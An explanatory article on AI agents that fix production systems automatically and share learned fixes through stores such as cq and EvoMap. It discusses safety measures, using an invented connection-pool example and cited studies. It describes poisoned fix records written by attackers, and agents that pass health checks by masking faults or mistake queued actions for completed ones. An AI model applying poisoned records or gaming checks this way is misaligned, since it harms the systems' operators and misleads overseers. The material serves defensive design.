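# Automatic remediation and shared learned fixes among AI agents in production: how it works and how to keep it safe

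## How agents record, share and apply fixes

Automatic remediation means changing a running system to end a failure without a person deciding on that particular change. Engineers have long used software for the simplest cases, such as restarting a crashed program. In newer systems, an agent chooses the remedy. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It can read the logs of a failing service, work out a likely cause, change a setting and check whether the errors stop. It can also record what worked, and other agents that search those records can apply the same remedy without repeating the investigation.

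Sharing fixes saves work, but it also lets a bad fix do more damage. An engineer who copies a fix from a web forum usually reads it first and tries it on one machine, while every agent that finds a shared fix may apply it within seconds.

The terms for this kind of work are not yet standard. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "AgenticOps" for agents that maintain ordinary computer systems and "AgentOps" for the maintenance of agents themselves. It divides maintenance into monitoring, anomaly detection, root cause localization and resolution. An agent that shares its fixes must also store what it learned and search what others stored.

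### One pass through the loop

In a hypothetical example, service A runs as two instances, identical copies that split the traffic between them. Every request needs a database connection. Opening one is slow, so each instance keeps a pool of up to 50 open connections for requests to reuse. One afternoon traffic rises until all 50 connections on each instance are busy, and new requests time out after waiting a few seconds for a free one.

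The agent that looks after A detects the trouble through telemetry (the logs, metrics and traces that a running system emits). A slow query or a network fault could also cause the rise in timeouts, so the agent looks further and finds both pools full and the database lightly loaded. It writes a failure report, which records what broke, the evidence and the diagnosis, and then raises the limit from 50 to 200 connections per instance. The two instances can now open at most 400 connections, within the 500 that A's database accepts, and the timeouts stop.

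Next the agent stores a fix record, an entry that pairs the failure with the remedy that ended it and the conditions under which the remedy applies. The record goes to a shared store, a database where several agents add and retrieve such records. Other agents may not see it immediately. Promotion is the step that makes a submitted record visible to them, and a careful operator requires tests or human review before this step. The record should also include its provenance: who wrote it, what evidence it was based on, and what anyone later derived from it.

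Some weeks later another service starts timing out, and its agent searches the store for records of similar failures, a step called retrieval. A fix for a similar failure may not suit this system, so a good record includes preconditions, which are testable statements that must be true of a system before anyone applies the fix to it. For the pool fix, the obvious precondition is that the number of instances times the new limit stays within what the database accepts. The agent may then reach an approval gate, where the action stops until a person or a fixed rule allows it. A contributor to *What if AI agents could turn solved edge cases into shared automation?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, distinguishes knowing a fix from trusting it and from being authorised to run it. The distinction is useful because retrieval gives the agent only the knowledge.

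If the change passes the gate, the agent can still limit the risk with a staged rollout, applying the change to a few machines or services first and to more only if those stay healthy. It reads the telemetry again to see whether the failure has ended and whether anything else has broken. If things are worse, it performs a rollback, which returns the system to its previous state. Some actions, such as sending ten thousand emails, cannot be undone. The only option then is a compensating action, which offsets the effect of the original, such as sending a correction to the same addresses.

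Finally, the agent writes the outcome back to the store so that the next reader knows whether the fix worked here. If a record turns out to be bad, someone has to remove it from the store, from every agent that adopted it, and from every record derived from it.

Companies already run versions of this loop. OpenSearch's *From Midnight Alerts to Autonomous Recovery* (2026) describes one that the IT firm Noventiq helped to build. The system detects an anomaly, investigates the logs, retrieves similar past incidents, proposes a cause and a fix, carries out the fix (some kinds only after human approval) and stores the outcome. The account was written by a marketing director at the OpenSearch project. It reports faster resolution but gives no figures, so it is evidence that companies build such loops, but not of how well the loops work.

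### What older self-healing systems did

Self-healing infrastructure existed before language models, in two common forms. Under a restart rule, a supervising program kills and relaunches any process that stops answering health checks. A scripted runbook is a repair procedure that an engineer has coded to run when a particular alert fires. Wang and colleagues trace the progression from manual work through rule-based automation to "AIOps", the use of machine learning to automate IT operations. AIOps tasks include detecting anomalies, tracing causes and reducing redundant alerts.

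With restart rules and scripted runbooks, people wrote every remedy in advance. For Service A, an engineer would have had to foresee that the pool might fill, choose a new limit and attach the change to an alert. Engineers couldn't foresee every failure, so older systems left most unusual ones to whoever was on call. But the full list of actions the software could take in production was short enough for a person to read, and the engineer who wrote a script generally knew the service it would run on.

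A store of learned fixes has neither of those properties. Entries are added without a human author, and the agent that applies one has usually never worked on the system it came from. Retrieval also introduces errors, so an agent can pick the wrong fix even when every fix in the store is correct. Wang and colleagues note that agents' long-term memory, typically a database searched by similarity of meaning, suffers from inaccurate recall and noisy evidence, and that retrieved material can conflict with what the model learned in training.

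The OpenAI forum thread proposes a partial return to the older approach. An agent would investigate only failures that existing automation does not cover, and each verified solution would become an ordinary script that runs without a model. The poster argues mainly that running a script is much cheaper than having a model reason through the same incident a thousand times. A script is also easier to inspect than a model's fresh reasoning, though it still has to fit the system it runs on.

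### cq, a working example

Several projects, including EvoMap and Mozilla.ai's cq, now let agents exchange what they have learned. cq is convenient to study because its data format and scoring constants are public. Mozilla.ai introduced it in late March 2026, about a month after starting work on it, and heise's *Mozilla cq* described it as an early proof of concept. The software is still at version 0.x, and users should expect breaking changes, according to its documentation.

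cq serves coding agents, not agents that run production systems, although its documentation names operations work as a later use. It also covers only the sharing half of the loop. An agent gets a piece of advice from cq, and whatever happens to a live system after that is the agent's doing.

Wilson (2026) argues in *Proposal*, the project's founding document, that agents everywhere hit the same faults and pay for the same investigation again and again. His usual example is a quirk he attributes to the payment company Stripe. When a program sends too many requests, Stripe's interface replies with a success code and puts the error in the body of the message. An agent that does not know this writes faulty code, watches it fail and starts over. Wilson, writing when the project was weeks old, gives illustrative figures in which 847 agents in 312 organisations have confirmed a warning about this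 quirk, and the warning saves the next agent about 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process and vendors bill for).

*Introduction*, the front page of cq's documentation, lists five tools for agents: query, propose, confirm, flag and status. The agent has written instructions to query before unfamiliar work or after an error, propose when it has found something that would save another agent time, confirm advice that proved correct, and flag advice that is wrong or out of date. At the end of a session, a developer can also run a command that makes the agent review its work for lessons it missed.

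cq's version of a fix record is the "knowledge unit". The project's *Schema* page defines its fields, and the right-hand column here fills them in for the invented pool fix.

| Field | What it holds | The pool fix as a unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | What happened, in up to 500 characters | Requests time out because the connection pool is full |
| Detail | Why it matters, in up to 8,000 characters | All 50 connections per instance were busy while the database had room |
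| Action | What to do, in up to 2,000 characters | Raise the pool limit to 200 per instance |
| Domains | One to 16 topic tags | database, connection-pool, timeout |
| Context | Languages, frameworks, a general pattern | java, spring |
| Evidence | Confidence, confirmations, dates | 0.5, one confirmation, today |
| Flags | Reports that the unit is stale, incorrect or a duplicate | None |

A cq unit can also name its creator and a newer unit that replaces it. It has no standard field for a precondition that a program could test before passing the advice on. An agent could write "check how many connections your database accepts" into the detail or the action, or add an extra field, but other installations may not understand that field.

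The search has the same gap. cq scores relevance as a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.55 for topic tag overlap and 0.15 each for matching language, framework and pattern. The overlap is the number of tags the query and unit share, divided by the number of distinct tags across both. A service with the same tags, language and framework as Service A gets the maximum score on all three, however many instances it runs.

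#### How a unit gains confidence

The original announcement, *cq*, says "Knowledge earns trust through use, not authority". Each unit of knowledge has a confidence score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 with each confirmation and falls by 0.15 with each flag. Five confirmations take a new unit to the maximum, and four flags then bring it below 0.5. cq's instructions to agents, in a copy on the skills directory SkillsMP, warn that a unit below 0.5 may be stale or disputed. They describe confidence as "a social signal, not a freshness guarantee" and tell the agent to verify the advice whatever the score.

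A request to confirm a unit contains only the unit's identifier. It does not include the system the confirming agent was working on, the test it ran or how long it kept monitoring afterwards. *Architecture*, the project's design document, proposes a scheme in which three confirmations from three independent organisations count for more than 800 from two. The published scoring constants include no such weighting, and the published format does not record how many organisations have confirmed a unit.

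#### Who can see a unit

cq has three tiers. A local unit sits in a database file on the developer's own machine and never leaves it. A private unit, which the design documents place in the "remote" or organisation tier, sits on a server that a team shares. A public unit belongs to the Global Commons, which any agent may query. The plan is for knowledge to climb. An agent notes a lesson, a reviewer in the organisation approves it for colleagues, and later someone strips out the company's particulars and nominates it for the commons, where a human reviewer looks again. Nomination leaves the original in place, so a team does not lose a useful unit because the commons turned it down.

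Some of these features were missing at the start, according to a review of cq's early code, titled *cq*, by the maintainer of Commonplace, another knowledge-base project. The code already included the human review gate, so agents could retrieve a team unit only after someone had approved it. The identity system, the filters against malicious instructions and the commons existed only as designs, and no filter ran when an agent proposed a unit. Mozilla.ai has since shipped a good deal more, so the review describes only an early version.

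At first, users either kept their units on one machine or ran their own server. *cq exchange* announced a store that Mozilla.ai hosts. A developer signs in with a GitHub or Google account, gets a private area reachable from any computer, and issues expiring keys to the agents. The same release opened the Global Commons for reading. Mozilla.ai fills the commons itself, and outsiders cannot yet nominate units. Shared areas for organisations are still to come, but a team can run its own server until then. The public part of cq therefore does not yet involve the hardest case, in which strangers' agents write entries for each other's agents to use.

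#### The risks its authors name

Wilson doubts that human review as it stands can keep up with millions of contributions, and proposes that reviewers earn privileges as they do on Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers. He also concedes that, however many reviewers there are, they can judge only whether a unit looks correct, general and safe. They cannot recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation, so their approval means only that the unit is plausible.

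Another worry is that advice that was right six months ago may now do damage. In Wilson's draft, confidence in a unit decays if nobody reconfirms it within 90 days, but the published format has only the date of the last confirmation and a staleness flag. Wilson also expects agents that all follow the same best practices to stop finding new ones, and he describes a risk he calls "pay to pollute". Some systems require contributors to put down a deposit, which they forfeit if their entries prove bad. A rich company could treat the lost deposits as a marketing expense and fill the commons with advice to use its own product.

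In *First Line of Defense for cq*, Mozilla.ai worries that automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated suggestion over one's own judgement, could lead a developer to approve a unit that contains an access key or a customer's details. In one of its examples, an agent fixes a database timeout and the resulting unit reveals an internal network address. cq now runs a check called VIBE✓ on candidate units, sorts them into clean, soft concern and hard finding, and offers a cleaned-up version of any unit with a hard finding. The developer still decides whether to approve, and Mozilla.ai admits that someone close to a deadline may do so without looking.

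### Three ways to do harm

A shared store of fixes increases the blast radius of a bad decision (how much of a system, or how many systems, one action can damage). The damage can come from a mistake, an attack, or a correct fix applied in the wrong place.

Honest mistakes often start with a nearly correct diagnosis. Mozilla.ai's article on VIBE✓ gives the example of an agent that fixes a memory leak partly by deleting a loop that looked redundant. The application speeds up, and the fix succeeds by the agent's measure. But the loop also checked incoming data, and without it an attacker can insert commands into the application's database queries. If the agent shares that fix, other agents may repeat the deletion, see the same improvement in memory use and confirm the record in good faith.

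A poisoned fix is a record that an attacker wrote or influenced so that agents that reuse it cause harm. The attack can work even if the agent reading the record makes no mistake. For example, the record might describe Service A's timeouts accurately, with convincing evidence, and recommend sending database traffic through a "pooling server" that belongs to the attacker and might even stop the timeouts.

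A correct fix applied to the wrong service is harder to anticipate, because its record can be entirely accurate. In the same invented example, service B shows the same symptoms as A, with each instance's pool of 50 connections full and requests timing out. B has its own database, which also accepts 500 connections, but B runs six instances. At the old limit, they could open 300 connections in total. Raising the limit to 200 per instance would let them request 1,200, and the database would refuse any beyond 500. Because the pools open connections only as traffic requires, B may seem fixed during a quiet evening and then fail at the next morning's peak.

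Suppose five services as small as A had already used the record and honestly confirmed it. Under cq's scoring, the fix would have a confidence of 1.0 when B's agent found it, and a single flag after B's failure would lower that to 0.85.

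## Recording a fix and deciding whether it fits a new failure

Service B's agent could have avoided the failure with one multiplication, but it saw nothing in Service A's record that gave it a reason to check the number of instances against the database's cap. The agent writing a record has to include such facts while it still has access to the system, because the agents that read the record later usually won't have that access.

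### What a usable record contains

A usable fix record needs seven fields. The table shows them for the pool fix, with invented values where the example has not yet given any.

| Field | Entry for the pool fix | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptom | Requests time out after waiting a few seconds for a connection | Agents that meet the same failure cannot find the record |
| Evidence for the cause | All 50 connections busy on both instances, database lightly loaded | An agent whose timeouts come from slow queries raises the limit and adds load to a struggling database |
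| Exact change | Maximum pool size per instance, from 50 to 200 | The next agent guesses at the setting or the number |
| Preconditions | Instances times new limit must not exceed the database's cap | The fix reaches services like B, whose database cannot take it |
| Software versions | Releases of the pool library and the database | After an upgrade, the setting has a new name or a new meaning, and the change does nothing or does harm |
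| Outcome | Timeouts stopped in two minutes, and the database refused no connections over seven days of normal peaks | Nobody can tell a lasting fix from one that an agent judged on a quiet evening |
| Expiry date | Six months after the last check | Agents keep applying the fix to a system that has since changed |

A field can also be too vague to use. The exact change is the easiest field to leave vague, because a short summary reads better than a list of commands. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) tested whether a summary is enough. In their experiment, an agent fails a task, receives feedback until an evaluator accepts its work, and passes some account of the episode to a run on a related task. They used 100 pairs of tasks from ThinkingBox, a set of insurance and consulting workflows, and 100 pairs from APEX, a set of banking, law and consulting assignments.

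On ThinkingBox, agents given a summary of the accepted work succeeded on 56 of the 100 follow-up tasks, and agents given the same summary plus a log of the actions succeeded on 67. On APEX, adding the log raised the figure from 40 to 52 when the second run started with clean files, and from 40 to 44 when it inherited files from the first. Only the 12-point gain on APEX remained statistically significant after Zhang and Lin corrected for multiple comparisons, and it was not significant under their strictest corrections. One ThinkingBox case shows why a log might help. The summary included an instruction to set a ticket's type to "task", but the agent set the field only when it also had the log.

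### A knowledge base of post-mortems

Engineers have long written post-mortems, which record an incident's symptoms, root cause and repair. A team at the University of Washington has built agents that write and read their own. *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), an article on the ACM SIGOPS blog for operating-systems researchers, describes the team's system, the Self-Defining Operator (SDO). SDO takes an application from source code to a running deployment and then keeps it healthy. It works on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines and restarts them when they crash.

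SDO's knowledge base is a tree of files. One file summarises the application's architecture, another summarises all incidents so far, and each incident has its own post-mortem. An agent starts every session with the two summaries and opens individual post-mortems when it needs detail. Over time, agents condense incidents into patterns. For instance, a crash caused by a wrong port number for one database contributes to a general warning to check ports and hostnames against the deployment's configuration.

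One agent repairs the application, and a separate agent, the health judge, runs tests after each attempted repair. The health judge writes the post-mortem once the application is healthy. People can also read and correct the files.

The team tested SDO on SREGym, a benchmark of faults in Kubernetes applications. A knowledge base of post-mortems from an earlier run on the same benchmark cut the mean time to resolution by 38%. Because the agents had records of the faults they faced, this result shows how much memory helps when an old incident recurs, and is weak evidence about new ones.

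The team's second design replaced most of the post-mortems with something closer to a fix record. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes "playbooks", which are repair instructions with blanks for details such as the affected service. Each playbook has one or more "detectors", small programs that inspect the live system and contain no language model. One detector checks that every configuration object a deployed service refers to exists. If an object is missing, the detector returns the playbook for missing configuration, with the names of the service and the object filled in.

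SDO runs its detectors continuously but calls a language model only when one of them fires, which keeps costs low. It records each response in an outcome log as a success, a false positive or a false negative, and uses these labels to refine the detectors. The health judge writes general health checks from a person's definition of "healthy", and these catch failures that no specific detector covers. The agent that handles an incident cannot rewrite those checks to declare the incident resolved too early.

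Across 11 open-source applications, this design cut resolution time by 52% on recurring faults, including faults that came back with different symptoms. The team tested it on SREGym with new variants of the original faults added, which made the test harder than the one in March, but this is still a benchmark result reported by the system's own developers. SDO also keeps each application's memory in that application's code repository, whereas a shared store depends on fixes transferring between applications. In their March article, Li and colleagues listed this transfer as an open problem, because what looks like the same fault may need a different fix in a system that is arranged differently.

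### How an honest agent stores a wrong lesson

Agents usually decide what to store by looking at results, and a result can be right for the wrong reasons. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on working copies of websites. Among 7,937 attempts that the benchmark accepted as correct, a language model judge flagged 412, about 5%, as lucky. In 345 of those, the agent had given no answer. The correct answer to some tasks is "N/A", and the automatic marker often accepted a blank response from an agent that had stopped early. Two people reviewed a sample of 200 accepted attempts. Where they agreed and reached a conclusion, they confirmed 86 of the judge's 94 flags.

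Hippo is a memory system, so a lucky success could become a lesson for later tasks. An early version did this on a copy of GitLab, a code-hosting site. One task asked which of the projects a user had contributed to had more than 100 stars, GitLab's equivalent of likes. The correct answer was "N/A". The component that wrote lessons had access to this answer, and it produced a lesson that advised returning "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. The advice is correct as written, but it doesn't explain how to check whether any project passes. Agents retrieved the lesson on three related tasks and returned "N/A" each time, although the correct answers named projects. All 24 attempts failed, eight on each task.

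A later version wrote a better lesson, which was to open the project list, select the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. With this lesson, all eight attempts succeeded on each of the same three tasks and on a fourth. But between the two versions, Song and colleagues had stopped the system from learning from lucky successes and had hidden the correct answer from the lesson writer. They caution that the comparison cannot show how much the judge contributed and does not evaluate the current version of Hippo.

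Similar coincidences are common in production systems. Suppose Service A's agent had restarted a cache just as the afternoon traffic fell. The drop in traffic would have stopped the timeouts, but the agent could have stored "restart the cache" as the fix, with telemetry that appeared to support it.

Some repairs remove the symptom but leave the fault in place. Li and colleagues report that SDO sometimes relaxed a resource limit when the real problem was a memory leak. The application passes its health tests after such a change, so an agent that judges repairs by those tests would record a success.

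Agents also mistake a submitted request for a completed one. In one Hippo task, the agent had to mark every version of a product as out of stock in a shop's administration page. In some attempts, it stopped when the page reported that the update was queued. In several others, it took a success notice from an earlier job as confirmation of the new one. Agents can make the same mistake with deployment tools that accept a change minutes before it takes effect.

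One attempt is weak evidence for a general lesson, even when nobody misreads the result. A repair may fail because the plan was wrong or because the agent carried out a good plan badly. Hippo therefore makes eight attempts at each task and compares them, and its instructions forbid the lesson writer from concluding "never do this" after a single failure. When Song and colleagues stored separate summaries of the attempts, agents succeeded on 61.3% of WebArena tasks, compared with 64.2% with no memory. Lessons from comparing the attempts raised the success rate to 70.1%. They note that the two kinds of lesson may also have differed in number and length.

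A live outage can't be replayed eight times, so the Washington team is exploring the use of an agent that deliberately breaks an application's configuration before real incidents happen. Because the agent caused the fault, the correct repair is known, and SDO's lesson can be checked against that repair.

#### When a correct repair makes a bad lesson

Zhang and Lin's main experiment tested whether a repaired episode is more useful for the next task than the failed original. On ThinkingBox, agents succeeded on 67 of 100 follow-up tasks with the full history of the repaired episode, 23 with the history of the failed one, and 42 with no history. On APEX, the repair did not help. With clean files, agents succeeded on 45 tasks with either history and 47 with none.

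Individual cases suggest a reason for the difference. Many ThinkingBox tasks shared a procedure (open a ticket, do the work, close the ticket) that stayed valid when the customer changed. In one APEX pair, by contrast, an evaluator had approved a financial valuation that discounted cash flows over full years, but the next request explicitly asked for mid-year discounting. The agent calculated both versions and submitted the full-year one, apparently because its notes described that method as approved by the user. It had passed this second task when it didn't have the notes from the repaired one.

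Zhang and Lin suggest storing an obligation with the conditions that justify it, though they say their cases do not prove that the mark of approval caused the error. In the pool fix, the figure of 200 was a local choice for two instances and one database, but other services can use the rule of comparing the total with the database's cap.

### Agents imitate what they retrieve

A wrong record does more harm when an agent copies it than when the agent treats it as a hint to examine. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to copy stored records. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this "experience-following", and whether it helps or hurts depends on the quality of the stored output.

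The experiment used three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on a network. Each began with 100 to 180 examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks under one of four storage rules. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
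| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything did worse than storing nothing new in all three cases, although the gap for network attacks was tiny. Errors also compounded, because an agent would copy a flawed example, store its own flawed result, and later copy that. Strict selection gave the best results, but it relied on an answer key, which Xiong and colleagues used as a stand-in for human review. An operations agent has no answer key, so its situation is closer to the third row, where a model approved what was stored. That helped greatly with health records but left the driving agent performing worse than it did with only its starting memory.

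Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so one might expect newer agents to be more discerning. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, gives some reason for doubt. It includes 76 tasks that agents solved in three out of three runs without memory. When the agents had memory, its researchers found 115 failed runs in which a stored item had visibly shaped the wrong decision or edit. They sorted the failures into four overlapping types, which translate easily to the pool fix:

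- **Compatibility mismatch:** the stored solution rests on assumptions that don't hold, as when B's agent copies A's limit.
- **Misapplied transfer:** the agent changes the wrong component, such as the pool of a service that merely calls the slow one.
- **Scope expansion:** the agent raises the limit on ten services when one had the problem.
- **Failure to revise:** the database starts refusing connections, and the agent keeps to the plan.

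Failure to revise was the least common type of error. The agents more often made mistakes when choosing or adapting the fix, before any contrary evidence appeared. An attacker can exploit the same habit of copying by planting a false experience.

### Why similarity is not applicability

Most stores find records by comparing text. A model converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It converts the new failure report in the same way, and the store returns the records with the closest embeddings. The ranking can use only what the texts contain. B's failure report might match A's word for word. Neither agent had a reason to mention the number of instances, because it is not a symptom, and a better embedding model would not recover it.

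Past failures can still be a useful guide within one system. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined failures in three multi-agent systems and found that each system failed in its own few ways. For RCLAgent, which looks for the causes of faults in large applications, about 95% of failures came from missing a critical trace or querying metrics wrongly. Neither type occurred in the other two systems, which write and edit code. Those two shared one common type, incorrect code, which accounted for a little under half of the failures in each. The samples appear to be small, since the published percentages fit totals of 29, 19 and 39 failures. The pattern supports a store for one system more than a store shared by many.

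The same team tested whether ordinary embeddings could find related episodes. They collected 45 records of RCLAgent's reasoning, five for each of nine questions, and had people confirm that each group of five belonged together. Two embedding models then searched for matching records, and their top ten results contained 13.3% and 22.2% of the correct ones. Picking ten of the 45 at random would find about 22% on average, so if those 45 were the whole collection, neither model did better than chance.

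EAGER uses an embedding model trained on agents' reasoning to spot steps that resemble past failures, and has the agent reconsider when it finds one. With EAGER, RCLAgent ranked the right cause first in 30.2% of cases, up from 28.5%, and placed it in its top ten in 70.0%, up from 68.1%. Part of this small gain may come from the extra chance to reconsider rather than from the comparison with past failures. Zhang and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary.

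A similarity search also returns a lesson when nothing suitable exists. Song and colleagues tested this with 752 requests to Hippo's memory, of which 389 had no matching lesson in the store. They counted a lesson as a match if it came from a task built on the same template. Standard search methods returned a lesson in nearly all 389 cases. With a minimum similarity score, the search returned nothing in 72.2% of those cases, but it found only a third of the lessons that did match.

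Hippo retrieves the five most similar lessons, then has a language model decide whether any of them fits the task. When a matching lesson existed, this method selected one 75.2% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the best standard search. When none existed, it still supplied an unsuitable lesson 38% of the time, which is far too often if an agent applies lessons to a live system without review.

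Advice on how to investigate a failure may transfer to new failures better than the fix itself. In *AOI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed runs on 37 simulated cloud tasks into corrected plans. With these plans, a smaller model's average success at detecting faults rose from 50% to 64%. Its success at locating the faulty component fell slightly, from 26.2% to 24.6%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to live conditions that can't be predicted when a plan is written. The smaller model repaired nothing with or without the plans. Yang and colleagues explain that repairs depend on the specific fault, but there were only three repair tasks, too few to support much of a conclusion.

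### Writing the precondition

For the pool fix, the missing condition fits on one line:

**instances × new limit ≤ connections the database accepts**

The cap is 500 in both cases, so A meets the condition (2 × 200 = 400) and B does not (6 × 200 = 1,200), no matter how closely the symptoms match.

The agent has to read all these numbers from the system it is working on, since the values in the record describe a different one. If it can't obtain a number, it should treat the condition as unmet. The same line also gives the highest limit B could use. Dividing 500 by 6 and rounding down gives 83 connections per instance, or 498 in total. An agent might propose that limit, but it would be a new fix, and nobody has shown that 83 connections per instance are enough to stop B's timeouts.

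Even this condition is too simple for many real services. Kubernetes often starts a new instance before it stops an old one during an update, and many services add instances automatically when traffic rises. If A ever runs a third instance, its total becomes 600 and the original fix breaks A as well. Other programs may also use the same database. A safer version covers both problems:

**highest number of instances × new limit + other programs' connections ≤ connections the database accepts**

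With a maximum of three instances and no other programs, A's limit could be at most 166.

The test for the remedy is separate from the test for the cause. An SDO-style detector for full pools would correctly fire on both A and B, because both pools are full. A record for automatic use needs one check that the same fault is present (the pool is full and the database is lightly loaded) and another that this system can tolerate the change.

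Many systems write such conditions in ordinary language, and this can work. In one Hippo task, agents had to find the customer with the most completed orders in a shop. Some attempts produced advice to use a general report of order counts, and others produced advice to use a list filtered by order status. Hippo combined the two into one lesson, with the condition that the general report is suitable only when orders of every status should be counted. On a related task, all eight attempts that used the lesson succeeded, compared with two of eight without memory.

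A model still has to interpret conditions written in words. Another Hippo lesson explained how to add up spending on one category of goods, including a share of the shipping cost. It raised the result on one later task from no successes to eight out of eight. All eight attempts at a second task that retrieved the lesson failed, because its way of dividing the shipping cost was wrong for that task. If a condition only requires counting, a few lines of code can check it without relying on a model's interpretation. Other conditions are hard to check in code, such as whether a loop that looks redundant also protects the database, and fixes that depend on them are poor candidates for automatic use.

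### Records that go out of date

A record can pass every check when an agent writes it and become wrong later, even if no one edits it. Li and colleagues give the example of a post-mortem that attributes a crash to a missing environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. Engineers later rewrite the program so it no longer uses the variable. An agent that finds the old post-mortem may waste time investigating a cause that no longer exists, or put the useless setting back.

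*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises a Financial Times account that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. This was not automatic remediation, because a person made the change, but the outdated information reached production in the same way, by being retrieved and then trusted.

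Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. Amazon says that the cause was unrelated to AI, that no AI-written code was involved, and that its systems let one user's error spread further than it should have. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon has not published a technical post-mortem that would resolve the disagreement.

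Adding a corrected record beside the old one may not be enough. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how memory biases agents' answers, found that an outdated memory can still influence an answer even when the agent recognises the newer one. Its example concerns a user's personal profile, and nobody has shown the same effect for operational fixes. The finding is still a reason for a store to stop returning an old record once a newer one replaces it, rather than rely on the agent to ignore the old one.

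Xiong and colleagues tested two automatic rules for deleting records. One removes records that agents have rarely retrieved recently. In most of their tests, it shrank the memory by more than half and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The rule is flawed for operations because it would delete the fix for a failure that happens once a year before anyone needed it again.

The other rule removes a record after agents have retrieved it a set number of times with poor average results. When an answer key was used to score the results, the rule raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model scored them instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model misjudged results, which led the rule to delete useful records. The rule also needs several poor results before it removes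 a record, and in production each of those could be an outage.

Once a record's expiry date passes, the store can withhold it from automatic use, even if the fix has never failed, until an agent has checked its preconditions and software versions against a current system. A major upgrade of the pool library or the database should trigger the same check early, since it can make the record wrong long before the six months are up.

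## Testing and ranking fixes before other agents see them

A record can have every field filled in and still describe a fix that doesn't work. The store's operator has to decide how much proof to require before promoting a fix.

The policy that takes the least work is to accept the author's own tests. Service A's agent has already seen the timeouts stop, so the store accepts the fix without testing it again. This misses whatever the author missed, such as a recovery that was really caused by falling traffic.

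In independent rerunning, someone other than the fix's author recreates the failure and tries the fix. The operator pays for a test environment and for the work of building each test case. The result covers only the conditions tested, so a test on a copy of A with two instances would not show what happens with six.

A store can also wait for other agents to confirm a fix, which is how units in cq gain confidence. However, the first users run an unproven fix on live systems, and a failure that happens once a year will produce hardly any confirmations. The store also has to show the record to some agents early, because agents can't confirm a record they can't see.

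Human review takes skilled people's time and delays every fix. Curators who only read a record can judge whether the fix is plausible, as Wilson conceded about cq, but not whether it works. They are most useful for problems that no test covers, such as the deletion of the loop that had also been checking incoming data.

EvoMap, a public network where agents exchange solutions, relies on authors' tests, other agents' feedback and an automatic score, with little human review. *Behind EvoMap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this works in practice. It is the best evidence so far on promoting solutions without curators, although it covers all kinds of agent instructions, not only repairs to production systems.

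### How EvoMap packages a fix

EvoMap's client program, Evolver, stores solutions locally for an agent. The agent searches these first and then the Hub, EvoMap's central server. The agent works out a new solution only if both searches fail.

EvoMap splits what cq would put in one unit into separate "assets". One type, a Gene, is a general method for a class of problems, with preconditions for using it, constraints on what the agent may touch, and validation commands (tests that must pass afterwards). A Gene for the pool fix might apply when requests time out. Its method would be to compare the pool with the database's load, its constraint would forbid changes to the database, and its validation command would run a named load test.

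A Capsule stores the solution to one specific case, such as raising the limit from 50 to 200. It also contains a trigger that other agents can search for, such as an error message, and metadata about how well the solution has performed. An EvolutionEvent is the audit record that links the Capsule to the Gene it is based on and logs the size of the change and the outcome.

After trying a change, Evolver runs the Gene's validation commands. It saves the Capsule if they pass and reverts the change if they fail. EvoMap calls the saved Capsule a "validated fix", but at this point only the author's agent has tested it, using tests that the author's side chose.

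The agent can then publish the Gene and Capsule together. EvoMap's *Glossary* describes the EvolutionEvent as optional, and Ye and colleagues found only 95 of them alongside 792,481 Capsules. An agent that finds a fix on the hub can therefore almost never see how its author arrived at it.

### The promotion score

The hub rejects close copies of existing assets and hides the rest as "candidates" until they qualify for promotion. Every hour it recalculates a quality score called the GDI, or Global Desirability Index. With each component on a scale from 0 to 100, the published formula is:

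**GDI = 0.35 × intrinsic + 0.30 × usage + 0.20 × social + 0.15 × freshness**

The intrinsic component comes from information supplied at publication. The usage component reflects how often other agents fetch the asset and run it successfully, and the social component reflects their votes and reviews. Freshness decays with a half-life of about 62 days when nobody uses, votes on or checks the asset.

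An asset needs a GDI of at least 25 for promotion. EvoMap's *Evolution Mechanism* lists five further conditions:

- an intrinsic score of at least 40 (0.4 on EvoMap's own scale)
- a stated confidence of at least 0.5
- a success streak of at least one
- a publisher reputation of at least 30
- no majority of validators reporting failure

These conditions are weaker than they look. Authors supply the confidence and streak values themselves, and a new publisher starts with a reputation of 50, which already meets the minimum. An asset that no validator has examined also passes the validator rule as worded.

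Usage can't help much at this stage either, because other agents can't find a candidate until the hub promotes it. The usage component can correct the ranking later, but only after the asset is available to other agents.

### What the hub contained

Ye and colleagues collected their data through EvoMap's public interfaces from 11 February to 30 March 2026. They obtained 799,389 Genes, 792,481 Capsules and details of 128,054 agents, and the data included validation commands, scores and usage counts.

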